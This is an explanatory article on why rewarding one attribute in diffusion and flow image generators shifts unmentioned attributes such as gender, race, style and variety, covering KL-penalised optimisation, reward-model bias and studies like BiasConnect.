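# Side effects of rewarding a single attribute in image generation

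## How a reward changes an image generator

Suppose a designer wants a portrait generator to produce older-looking faces, so she scores each image by how old the face looks and trains the generator to raise that score. The faces get older, but more of them are also men, although neither the score nor the prompt involved gender.

In this field, a reward is a score given to an image for something a designer wants. Designers use rewards partly because prompts cannot express everything. For instance, people rarely caption a photograph with its file size, so no prompt will reliably produce a small file. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) rewarded small files instead. The approach has spread quickly. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025) counted 13 papers on reinforcement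 learning for visual content in 2019 and 2020, and 91 between the start of 2024 and the end of July 2025.

### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns by cleaning up spoiled images. During training, a program takes an image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ in a known proportion,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon,$$

and adjusts a neural network until it can predict the noise from the mixture. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little of it at each step. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, took 50 steps per image with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator.

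Many newer generators use flow matching instead. Here the mixture lies on a straight line between an image $x_0$ and a sample of noise $x_1$, so that $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which points from the image to the noise. The sampler follows that velocity backwards from noise to image, commonly with the plain Euler steps that *OP-GRPO* (2026) describes. With the weights and the prompt fixed, the starting noise then settles the whole picture. (Some diffusion samplers add fresh noise along the way.)

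In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues switched off their fine-tuning for ten denoising steps at a time and found that early steps mostly determine the image's content and late steps its fine detail.

The network receives the prompt as an extra input at every step. Most systems also exaggerate the prompt's effect. They compute one prediction with the prompt $c$ and one without it, then move from the second past the first using $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)$, where $w$ sets the strength. Details the prompt leaves open, such as the age of "an engineer" or the wall behind her, come from the starting noise and from patterns in the training images. Those patterns can even override the plain meaning of the prompt. When Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, gave Stable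 Diffusion the prompt "Four roses", it tended to produce images related to whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name.

### What the reward models score

A reward model is a program that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a single score. It can be as simple as a file-size calculation. Most of the ones in this literature are neural networks, though, and the same few names keep coming back:

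- CLIP score rates how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar internal representations, and the score is that similarity.
- The LAION aesthetic predictor rates how good a picture looks, on a scale of 1 to 10. It is a linear model on top of CLIP's representation of the image, fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The highest-rated images were mostly artwork, as Black and colleagues note.
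- ImageReward predicts how trained annotators would rank several images for one prompt. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, fitted it to about 137,000 comparisons.
- PickScore predicts which of two images a user would choose for a prompt of the user's own. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected the choices through a web app.
- The HPS family (Human Preference Score, most often in its second version, HPSv2) predicts which of two generated images people prefer for the same prompt.

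ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS models are preference models, meaning that they learn from people's choices between images. ImageReward's training shows how this works. Given a prompt $T$, a preferred image $x_i$ and a rejected one $x_j$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(f(T, x_i) - f(T, x_j)\big),$$

where $f$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a probability. So the model learns that one image beat another and never learns why. If the winners tend to differ from the losers in lighting, pose and face all at once, any of these can end up raising the score.

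The scores also predict only roughly what people like. On held-out comparisons, Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward picked the same image as the annotator 65% of the time, compared with 57% for the aesthetic predictor and 55% for CLIP score; guessing would give 50%. The researchers themselves agreed with one another only 71% of the time. A single score also has to average over different tastes, as PickScore does by giving everyone the same reward. The Pick-a-Pic data record which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this to fit separate rewards for 631 people.

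### Four ways to use the score

Policy-gradient methods need nothing from the reward model except the number. The algorithm of Black and colleagues, DDPO, treats each denoising step as a decision with a known probability. It generates an image, scores it, and shifts the weights $\theta$ so that the steps behind high-scoring images become more probable:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big].$$

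One score $r$ multiplies every step. Nothing in the formula identifies which step, or which feature of the picture, earned it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought a related method to flow models. Since a flow sampler has no randomness after the start, they first add some at each step, in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images. They then generate a group of images from the same prompt and judge each one against the others:

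$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Four portraits of a teacher with age scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the two younger teachers get values of about −1.2 and −0.8, and the two older ones about +0.8 and +1.2. If the older two happen to be men, training makes all the steps that produced their portraits more probable, including those that determined their gender. Over many groups, such coincidences would average out, leaving the effect of any consistent correlation between age and gender. Comparison within a group is now the shared basis of what *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a rapidly growing family of methods.

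Many of these methods add a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty for drifting away from the base model, which is the generator before any reward training. At each step, the algorithm compares the changes that the current generator and the base model would make to the same noisy image, and the penalty grows with the difference. Fan and colleagues added it because a generator trained only on the reward may lose abilities it started with, and they proved that the per-step penalties together set an upper limit on how far the distribution of finished images can move. The penalty doesn't take content into account, so it treats an unwanted shift towards men the same way as an intended shift towards older faces.

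The KL penalty protects image quality. When Liu and colleagues rewarded correct object counts, colours and positions, their generator reached 95% on that task with or without the penalty. An automatic quality rating fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it, but only to 4.01 with it. The penalty lengthens training, and not every method uses it. The survey by Liang and colleagues shows a KL term in all the standard training pipelines, while *E-GRPO* (2026) leaves it out and cites earlier methods that did the same.

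When the reward model is a neural network, training can also use its gradient, which gives the direction each pixel would have to change for the score to rise. DRaFT, a method from Clark and colleagues, passes that gradient back through the sampler to train the generator. It raised LAION aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO. DRaFT keeps the original weights and trains small add-on matrices beside them (a technique known as LoRA), so a designer can later weaken the effect by scaling down the add-on.

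Researchers disagree about how far back through the sampling steps the gradient should go. AlignProp, the method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, sends it through a random number of steps, because sending it through all of them made the generator produce the same image for every prompt within two rounds of training. They suspect that a gradient through only a few late steps cannot tune the content. Clark and colleagues got their best results from the last step alone, and found that this still altered the whole sampling chain. Every step uses the same weights, so a reward applied directly to only the last step can also change the earlier steps that determine who is in the picture.

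Policy gradients and backpropagated gradients both change the generator's weights, so they affect every later image, including images for prompts not used in training. Black and colleagues trained with 45 animal names, and the effects carried over to other animals and to everyday objects. Clark and colleagues found that their generator sometimes produced richly detailed images even when the prompt called for a simpler style.

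Noise optimisation changes one image at a time and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. In *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024), the generator makes an image in a single step, reward models score it, and the gradient shifts the starting noise slightly towards a higher score. ReNO repeats this up to 50 times, which takes 20 to 50 seconds, and keeps the highest-scoring image. An extra term keeps the noise close to typical random noise. The score combines CLIP score, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 to reduce the influence of any one model's quirks.

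The simplest option is to generate several images and keep the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues, for example, show the best of 64. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) points out that this improves what the user sees without changing the model, though it requires generating all the rejected images too. The base model could have produced each chosen image, but the collection can still be lopsided. For example, if 70% of the people over sixty that a generator draws are men, a designer who keeps only images of people over sixty gets 70% men without training the model.

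### What counts as a side effect

An attribute is a property of an image that a viewer can judge separately, such as apparent age, style, perceived gender or background. The target attribute is the one the designer intends the reward to raise or balance. An unmentioned attribute is one that appears in neither the prompt nor the reward's stated purpose. A side effect is a change in an unmentioned attribute caused by optimising the reward. Showing that the reward caused the change requires a comparison with the base model on the same prompts, because different random starts produce different pictures anyway.

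Under this definition, the change need not be a mistake or even an accident. When Black and colleagues rewarded an image generator for small files, the backgrounds behind the animals disappeared. Nobody had asked for empty backgrounds, but they do make a file smaller. The portrait case is more puzzling, because being a man does not make a face older.

Some side effects are visible only across many images. No single portrait of an older man is wrong, but a set of portraits can include too many of them. Black and colleagues found a stylistic side effect of this kind when they rewarded images for matching prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, captioned each image, and a program computed the reward by comparing the caption with the prompt. The images matched their prompts better, but nearly all of them also became cartoon-like or artistic.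 Any one cartoon of a cycling dolphin is a fair answer to the prompt, so the side effect was visible only in the smaller share of photographs.

Other side effects alter the person or scene in an image. They can be found by comparing images made from the same prompt and starting noise before and after the reward is applied. Eyring and colleagues give the example of a reward for a single colour, such as red. The car in the picture changed colour first, and then the background began to change too, because the reward was a sum over all pixels and changing the background also increased it. A similar side effect in a portrait would be a face that looks older but also looks like a different person.

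The remaining kind is lost variety, which can happen even when the mix stays balanced. For example, half the portraits may still show women, but always the same woman. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the reward with no KL penalty, their images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The automatic quality ratings did not drop, and the LAION aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 6.15. A score computed from one image at a time could hardly have detected the loss of variety. Optimising for a score does not always reduce variety. Eyring and colleagues compared images from 50 different starts per prompt and found them less alike after noise optimisation than before (average similarity fell from 0.77 to 0.71 for one generator), although one-step generators like theirs have unusually little variety to begin with.

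### Four explanations

Black and colleagues had two guesses about why the cartoons appeared. Most pictures of animals doing human things in the generator's training data may already have been cartoons, or LLaVA may recognise the content of a simple cartoon more easily. The first guess would place the entanglement (a dependence between attributes that makes one change when training pushes the other) in the generator, and the second in the reward model. Over-optimisation, which they left for future work, is a third possible explanation, and the way designers write rewards is a fourth. All four can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

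If learned correlations cause the side effect, the generator has learned to associate age with maleness from its training images. The side effect should then match the base model's own correlations, appear even under weak optimisation, and persist even with a reward that measures age perfectly. If the reward model scores more than the attribute it is named for, it should give different scores to two images that differ only in some other attribute, and it should push very different generators in the same direction. Over-optimisation means raising the score past the point where it still tracks what the designer wanted. Its side effects should be small early in training, grow as training continues, and shrink when the designer stops sooner or raises the KL penalty. If the objective is incomplete, the reward leaves out what should stay the same, so a person's identity or the background can drift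 in no particular direction without lowering the reward, until the designer adds a term to preserve it.

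## First explanation: the generator has learned attributes together

Rewarding a generator for older faces can make its portraits more male, even if the scorer measures only age, when the generator draws most old people as men. This effect can be derived exactly from the KL penalty, and the derivation leads to a test that distinguishes it from the effect of a scorer that rewards maleness directly.

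### What training with a KL penalty aims for

Write $p_0(x)$ for the probability that the base model produces image $x$, and $r(x)$ for the image's score. Training with a KL penalty looks for a new distribution $p$ that makes

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

as large as possible. The KL divergence is $\sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the base model, so a large $\beta$ keeps the new generator close to the old one.

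Putting both terms under one sum gives

$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

The expression under the fraction line is almost a probability distribution. It only needs dividing by its total, $Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$, so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

With this definition, the objective becomes

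$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

Training does not change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is maximized only when $p = p^*$. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives this proof for diffusion models. Korbak, Perez and Buckley had already derived the same optimum for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They interpreted it as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

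Researchers often call $p^*$ the tilted distribution. It multiplies the base model's probability for each image by a factor that depends only on the image's score. An image the base model never produces therefore still has probability zero, and two images with the same score keep the same relative probability.

Now let $a$ be the target attribute, such as age, and $b$ some other attribute, such as gender. If the reward depends only on $a$, every image with the same $a$ gets the same factor. The factor then cancels out of any comparison among those images:

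$$p^*(b \mid a) = \frac{p_0(a,b)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{p_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}} = p_0(b \mid a).$$

Adding up over all values of $a$ gives the new overall share of $b$:

$$p^*(b) = \sum_a p^*(a)\, p_0(b \mid a).$$

The reward changes $p^*(a)$, as the designer intended. If men make up the same share of old faces as of young faces in the base model's output, the overall share of men does not change. Otherwise it generally will, even with a flawless scorer.

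### The portrait example in numbers

If 20% of the faces a base model generates are old, and men make up 80% of the old faces and 45% of the young ones, then men make up 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 52% of all faces.

Suppose the scorer gives 1 to an old face and 0 to a young one, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Each old face becomes $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.39$ times as probable relative to each young face. The weights are then 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.478 for old faces and 0.8 for young ones, so old faces make up 1.478 / 2.278 = 64.9% of the total. The share of men rises by almost 16 percentage points, to 0.649 × 0.8 + 0.351 × 0.45 = 67.7%, even though the designer asked only about age.

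Now suppose the scorer also adds 0.3 whenever the face is a man's, a kind of preference that real reward models can have. The four groups now have different factors, so their weights are 0.16 × $e^{2.6}$ = 2.154 for old men, 0.04 × $e^{2}$ = 0.296 for old women, 0.36 × $e^{0.6}$ = 0.656 for young men and 0.44 for young women.

| | Base model | Reward for age only | Reward for age, plus 0.3 for men |
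|---|---|---|---|
| Old faces | 20% | 64.9% | 69.1% |
| Men, all faces | 52% | 67.7% | 79.3% |
| Men among old faces | 80% | 80% | 87.9% |
| Men among young faces | 45% | 45% | 59.9% |

With the flawless scorer, the side effect grows in a fixed ratio to the intended effect. Each extra percentage point of old faces raises the share of men by 0.35 points, because 80% of old faces are men, compared with 45% of other faces. A stronger KL penalty reduces both effects without changing this ratio, so a designer who raises $\beta$ to protect the gender mix also gets fewer old faces. The generator makes 93.2% old faces and 77.6% men with $\beta$ = 0.25, and 40.5% old faces and 59.2% men with $\beta$ = 1.

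Correlation can also raise the share of men to at most 80%, even if the generator makes only old faces, because 80% of the base model's old faces are men. The flawed scorer isn't bound by this limit, and at $\beta$ = 0.25 it raises the share to 92%.

### Comparing images of the same age

The overall share of men rises with both scorers, so the designer needs to look at the share of men among faces of the same age to tell which scorer they have. In general, the designer can find out why $b$ moved by comparing $b$ among images with the same $a$, before and after training. If $b$ is unchanged among those images, its correlation with $a$ explains the overall shift; otherwise, the scorer or the training caused it.

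Often both causes contribute, and the same comparison can separate their effects. With the flawed scorer, 69.1% of the faces are old. If men still made up 80% of old faces and 45% of young ones, they would be 69.2% of all faces. The actual share is 79.3%, so correlation accounts for about 17 points of the rise and the scorer's bonus for about 10.

The designer can also recognise a constant bonus for men because it multiplies the odds of a man by the same factor in each age group. Among old faces, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 7.3 to 1, and among young faces, from 0.82 to 1 to 1.49 to 1. The factor in both cases is $e^{0.3/0.5} \approx 1.82$, and multiplying its logarithm by $\beta = 0.5$ recovers the bonus of 0.3. If the factors differed, the designer should suspect something less simple, such as a scorer that favours only older men.

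The test needs a fair number of images. With 200 old faces from each generator, the difference between 80% and 87.9% is only a little over two standard errors. One in five base-model faces is old, so getting 200 of them requires generating about 1,000 portraits.

The age groups also have to be narrow. A real age scorer probably gives a higher reward to a face that looks 85 than to one that looks 65. If the base model has a different gender mix at those two ages, the share of men among "old" faces will change even though the scorer ignores gender. A separate judge should estimate the ages, or errors in the reward will also distort the groups.

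### Training that misses its target

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways reward training can fail. The target distribution may be wrong, or training may not reach it. The formula for $p^*$ describes only the target, and image generators have a particular difficulty reaching it.

The usual step-by-step KL penalty takes the starting noise as given, and the sampler draws that noise from the same bell curve before and after training. So the reward can make some images from a given start more probable than others, but it cannot shift probability from one start to another. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, proved that the resulting distribution therefore differs from the target by a factor that depends on the starting noise. If the sampler adds no noise after the start, each start leads to exactly one image, and an optimum under this penalty would be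 the same as the base model. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) notes that the bias is largest when the noise and the image are strongly coupled, as they are in flow matching.

This can upset the same-age comparison. As an extreme case, suppose the starting noise alone determined whether a portrait showed a man or a woman, and later random steps determined the age. With the flawless scorer and $\beta$ = 0.5, the share of men would stay at 52% throughout. Old faces would rise to 77% among the men and 40% among the women, or 59.1% overall. But the share of men among old faces would fall from 80% to 67.4%, so training would have moved the same-age share in the opposite direction from the expected side effect.

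Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fix the problem by adding enough randomness during fine-tuning that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. They call this a memoryless schedule and prove that fine-tuning with it produces the tilted distribution. After training, the designer can use a sampler without added noise.

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) raises a related objection. Penalizing the sampling steps discourages changes in the route from noise to image, even when the distribution of finished images stays the same. The penalty therefore controls the KL divergence in the derivation only indirectly. The proposed method keeps the step-by-step penalty because it stabilizes training, and adds a term that acts on the distribution of finished images.

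Yes-or-no rewards, like the score for "old" in the example, can also make a model's output less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with very simple models of sequences, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Training rewarded valid sequences, with a weak KL penalty. Base models produced valid sequences 25% to 42% of the time. Training pushed validity close to 100% for all eight random base models, but the variety of their output collapsed. The trained models ended up further from the target than other models of the same simple type. A portrait generator that collapsed like this could settle on a few old men, or a few old women, for reasons unrelated to the scorer.

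So the test is more informative when the share has not changed. If the share has changed, the designer still has to work out whether the scorer or the training caused the change. The quickest way is to check the scorer separately, on pairs of images that differ only in gender.

### The cartoon animals

The cartoons that Black and colleagues got from DDPO are a side effect that may have come from correlation. Each of their prompts described an animal riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes, chosen because Stable Diffusion struggles with animals doing human things. The reward used BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, to check whether LLaVA's description of the image covered everything in the prompt, and it had no term for style.

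On their project page, Black and colleagues call the change unintentional and mention only one of their two guesses, which concerns the generator's training data. If such scenes were more often cartoons in that data, a shift towards cartoons would make the prompt easier to match.

The bear example has the same structure as the portrait example. The target attribute $a$ is whether the image shows the requested scene, and $b$ is whether it is a cartoon. Suppose most of the base model's failures are photographs of an ordinary bear, and most of its successful pictures of a bear washing dishes are cartoons. Then more successes will mean more cartoons, even if the score does not depend on style.

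The same-$a$ test would compare the share of cartoons among successful images only. Black and colleagues describe the change from samples and don't give those counts. For some prompts the comparison would be impossible, since the base model had a success rate of zero on "a dolphin riding a bike". Under the formula for $p^*$, a picture with zero probability keeps zero probability. The generator learned to draw the scene because learning from other prompts carried over, and the cartoon style could have carried over in the same way. Black and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, so $p^*$ indicates the direction in which the base model's correlations would push, but not where training would end.

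Trying a different scorer is one way to test whether LLaVA was responsible. *Towards Better Alignment* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used DDPO with the same base model and the same kind of animal prompts, but with CLIP score as the reward. The images all turned into cartoons again, which makes it less likely that a quirk in LLaVA's descriptions was the cause. The scorer could still be responsible, because LLaVA also uses a CLIP network to process images, and cartoons may be easier for both scorers to interpret. A stronger test would keep the reward and use a generator trained on different pictures.

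Hu and colleagues attribute the shift to the training data, and they found a way to prevent it. Ordinary DDPO scores images generated from different starting noise, so rewarding a high-scoring cartoon also reinforces the steps that determined its style. Their method, B²-DiffuRL, generates an image partway, completes it several times from that point, and trains on the best and worst results. These versions share a rough layout and style, so style is unlikely to explain why one scored higher than another.

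With this change, images for the animal prompts kept the base model's styles. The inception score, which Hu and colleagues use to measure variety, was 1.318 for the base model, 1.289 after DDPO and 1.313 after B²-DiffuRL. On new prompts of the same type, the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, was 0.352 for the base model, 0.370 after DDPO and slightly better, at 0.375, after B²-DiffuRL, so the higher score did not require cartoons.

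Comparing images of the same style would prevent the shift whether the link between cartoons and success came from the generator or the scorer, so this remedy doesn't show which was responsible. The remedy also protects only attributes that are already in place when the branches separate. B²-DiffuRL starts with the last denoising steps and gradually extends training back to the first ones, so the siblings have less in common later in training.

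### Measuring learned links with prompts

The portrait numbers are invented, and the animal experiments don't include a count of cartoons among the base model's successes. The best source of measurements of how attributes occur together in real generators is research on demographic bias, which usually changes the prompt but not the generator's weights.

Some of these links come from details that look harmless. In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen give the example of "an assistant wearing a pink hat", where the hat may make the assistant more likely to be a woman. The links can also persist when the setting changes. *ContextBias* (2026) tested prompts that put a role in an unrelated setting, and a measure of how strongly images concentrate on a few attribute values rose from 0.452 to 0.499. If the generator had treated the role and the setting independently, the role's usual attributes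 should have become less dominant. Attributes of people were already concentrated and changed relatively little, while scene composition was more sensitive to context.

*Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a link using the prompt "face of successful man with his house" and a fixed random seed. Earlier methods for changing the man's race often changed the house as well. The paper's own method, Entanglement-Free Attention, changed his race and kept the house. It seems that a more selective intervention in the generator can separate the two attributes.

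Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another*, measured links of this kind with a tool called BiasConnect. They used 26 occupations and eight attributes: gender, age, ethnicity, body type, disability, emotion, clothing and environment. For each occupation, they wrote a plain prompt and counterfactual prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse". Each of five generators produced 48 images per prompt. A vision-language model, MiniGPT-v2, then answered multiple-choice questions about every image, such as whether the person was young, middle-aged or old.

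To simulate balancing gender among nurses, BiasConnect combines the results for male and female nurses in equal proportions and checks what has happened to the other seven axes. The result is a score called Intersectional Sensitivity:

$$IS_{xy} = \bar{w}^{\,\text{init}}_{B_y} - \bar{w}^{\,B_x}_{B_y}.$$

Here $B_x$ is the axis being balanced, and $B_y is the axis that may change as a result. $\bar{w}$ is the distance between the actual mix on $B_y$ and an ideal mix, which in most experiments means equal shares for all options. Shukla and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far, and rescale it so that 0 means perfectly balanced and 1 means completely one-sided. The score is positive if balancing $B_x$ also improved $B_y$ and negative if it made $B_y$ worse.

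In the portrait example, making half the faces old would raise the share of men from 52% to 62.5%. The distance from an even gender mix would grow from 0.04 to 0.25, so the score is −0.21. Balancing men and women, however, would only change the share of old faces from 20% to 19.6%, for a score of about −0.01. The same learned correlation can cause a large side effect when a designer balances age but almost none when she balances gender.

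BiasConnect's calculation is very close to the formula for a flawless reward. Both average the share of $b$ across the values of $a$, weighted by a new mix of $a$. In the reward formula, $\beta$ sets the new mix, whereas BiasConnect gives every value of $a$ equal weight.

Some of the links were strong. Making a set of athletes more ethnically diverse worsened the gender mix, with a score of −0.40, because most of the South Asian athletes were men. Other links helped. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew happier librarians when they wore informal clothes, so varying the clothes also improved the mix of emotions (+0.31).

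Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on which mix is treated as ideal. Shukla and colleagues first used equal shares as the ideal, then the mix in 48 Google images of computer programmers, who mostly wore informal clothes. For one generator, this switch changed the score for the effect of balancing clothing on clothing itself from +0.88 to −0.79, although the generator behaved the same way in both calculations. A designer who wants to know only whether an unmentioned attribute moved should look at the raw shares as well as the score.

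To see how often such links cause harm, Shukla and colleagues balanced each axis separately in Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ITI-GEN, which adds learned tokens to the prompt. In 29.4% of cases, another axis became less balanced. This figure counts every negative score, however small, and some of those will be noise. Leaving out 8 of the 48 images changed the scores by 10.5%, and leaving out 32 changed them by 31.3%. But the figure excludes cases where another axis became more balanced, which are also side effects.

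The judge, MiniGPT-v2, is another source of error. Replacing 5% of its answers with random wrong ones changed the scores by 10%. Systematic mistakes could distort the scores more than random ones. For instance, if the judge tended to overestimate the age of people in suits, BiasConnect would report a link between clothing and age that the generator did not have.

The scores that BiasConnect calculated in advance partly predicted the effects of balancing each axis with ITI-GEN. Across occupations, they had an average correlation of +0.65 with the scores measured afterwards. The correlation was +0.91 for musicians and +0.82 for lawyers. Balancing the axes with ordinary words in the prompt gave +0.95, which Shukla and colleagues don't find surprising because the predictions came from similar prompts. The 0.65 figure is more useful because ITI-GEN uses learned tokens instead of the words that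 produced the predictions, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

### Choosing what to correct first

If balancing one attribute can help or harm others, the order of corrections matters. Shukla and colleagues built a second tool, InterMit, to choose that order. The user lists axes and gives each one a weight. InterMit multiplies the sensitivity scores by those weights, finds the axis whose correction is predicted to bring the largest total improvement, and balances that one. It then generates new images, measures the remaining bias, and repeats the process until the weighted average falls below a threshold, which was 0.35 in the experiments.

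In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two to five axes per occupation, InterMit left an average bias of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN, which corrects every axis. InterMit also needed fewer corrections, with an average of 2.38 compared with 3.15.

Factors other than the better choice of axes could also explain this result. InterMit made its corrections by changing the words of the prompt, while ITI-GEN, the comparison method, used learned tokens. ITI-GEN was also used outside its normal range, since it can usually handle no more than three axes at a time, and 7% of its images contained no recognisable person. A fair test of the ordering would use the same correction method in both arms.

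The effect of the choice of axis is clearer in individual occupations. For accountants, the list had four axes: age, clothing, environment and ethnicity. InterMit corrected only ethnicity and environment and reached a remaining bias of 0.28, the same as ITI-GEN reached after correcting all four. For lawyers, correcting emotion alone reduced the combined bias in emotion and gender to 0.33, the same as correcting both. InterMit did less well on chefs, where a bias of 0.69 remained after it corrected both emotion and disability.

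### From prompts to rewards

Shukla and colleagues used no rewards in these experiments. They changed the prompts and left the generators' weights unchanged. Their results are still evidence that real generators link attributes, sometimes strongly, and that changing the mix of one attribute shifts others in a partly predictable way. This is relevant to rewards because even a flawless reward would act on the same links.

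Scores from images prompted with "an old lawyer" may not carry over to the old-looking lawyers produced by the plain prompt "a lawyer", because the word "old" brings its own associations. The formula for $p^*$ uses the gender mix among old-looking lawyers from the plain prompt. A designer can measure this before any training by generating a large set of images from that prompt, sorting them by age, and counting the gender shares in each age group. Weighting those shares by the new age mix predicts the side effect. Correlation cannot explain any difference between this prediction and the trained generator's output.

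Training on a reward, unlike prompting, changes the generator's weights, so it may alter the gender mix within each age group as well as the mix of ages. A designer who applied InterMit's approach to a series of rewards would therefore have to measure the links between attributes again after every round.

If the links in the base model are the whole problem, the designer can offset them. In the portrait example with $\beta$ = 0.5, adding 0.33 to the score of every woman's face would hold the share of men at 52%, but it would also lower the share of old faces from 64.9% to 59.1%. A different base model or a different $\beta$ would need a different bonus.

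## Second explanation: reward models score gender and race

The designer in the portrait example could check her age scorer on pairs of images that differ only in gender. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on the best-known reward models, for race as well as gender. They also used these models for noise optimisation, to see whether raising the score changed the people in the images. They concluded that reward models presented as measures of image quality also score who is in the image.

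### More sexualised images

In the first part of the study, Magid and colleagues used ReNO, the noise-optimisation method from Eyring and colleagues, with three one-step generators (SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD). They optimised each image for 100 steps, using one reward model at a time.

To look for sexualisation, the researchers used prompts such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza". The prompts combined two genders, six ethnic groups and 35 everyday objects, and none had sexual content. A classifier then rated each image's "not safe for work" content as neutral, low, medium or high, and the researchers flagged everything above neutral.

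With PickScore as the reward, the share of images flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin, as a share of the visible person, rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The largest rise in flagged images was 25 points, from PickScore on PixArt-α. ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor produced a similar gender gap on SD-Turbo. Some of the pictures show people losing their clothes or taking up sexualised poses. But the flagged images include the classifier's "low" category, so not all of the 19-point rise is nudity.

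### Changes of race and gender

The race experiment needed prompts that don't specify race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", and starting images of people from every group. Generators rarely produce such a mix from neutral prompts, so Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that would. First, a separate generator, FLUX.1-dev, generated three reference images for each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation. A gradient search then adjusted the noise until the resulting image's CLIP representation was close to that of the references. The search ran for 200 steps with a prompt that named the gender, then for another 200 with the neutral prompt.

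The search often failed. With 1,800 starting images, an even split would have been 450 for each of the four races, but the classifier labelled 1,114 of them White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino. (It compares an image's CLIP representation with averages from portraits of people who reported their own race and gender, so its labels carry CLIP's errors.)

Starting points found this way may also be fragile. If the generator normally draws a White doctor for that prompt, almost any change to the noise could make it draw one again. Magid and colleagues therefore added a control reward that is not learned from people or pictures. This "incompression" reward is a formula for the amount of fine detail in an image, based on the frequencies that JPEG compression uses. The main text of *Bias at the End of the Score* says it rewards fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards smoothness.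 The researchers ran it in both directions, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

The table pools the three generators. The columns for non-White subjects average the Asian, Black and Latino groups with equal weight. The columns for the White share cover all 1,800 images, and that share started at 62%.

| Reward | Non-White subjects labelled White, score maximised | White share, score maximised | Non-White subjects labelled White, score minimised | White share, score minimised |
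|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 95% | 25.4% | 52% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 90% | 30.4% | 63% |
| CLIP score | 36.2% | 67% | 13.9% | 60% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 54% | 23.6% | 63% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 19.9% | 44% | 27.4% | 66% |
| Control | 19.6% | 61% | 10.5% | 62% |

Even the control turned about a fifth of the non-White subjects White (15.0% of Asian, 10.4% of Black and 33.3% of Latino subjects). It also changed some White subjects into other races, so the total number of White subjects barely changed. HPS and ImageReward went far beyond the control, and CLIP score somewhat beyond it.

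PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, by contrast, turned about as many non-White subjects White as the control did, and they left the collection as a whole less White than before. With PickScore, 16% of White subjects became Black, compared with 2% under the control. So the collapse towards White faces occurred with HPS and ImageReward, and to a lesser degree CLIP, but does not hold for reward models in general.

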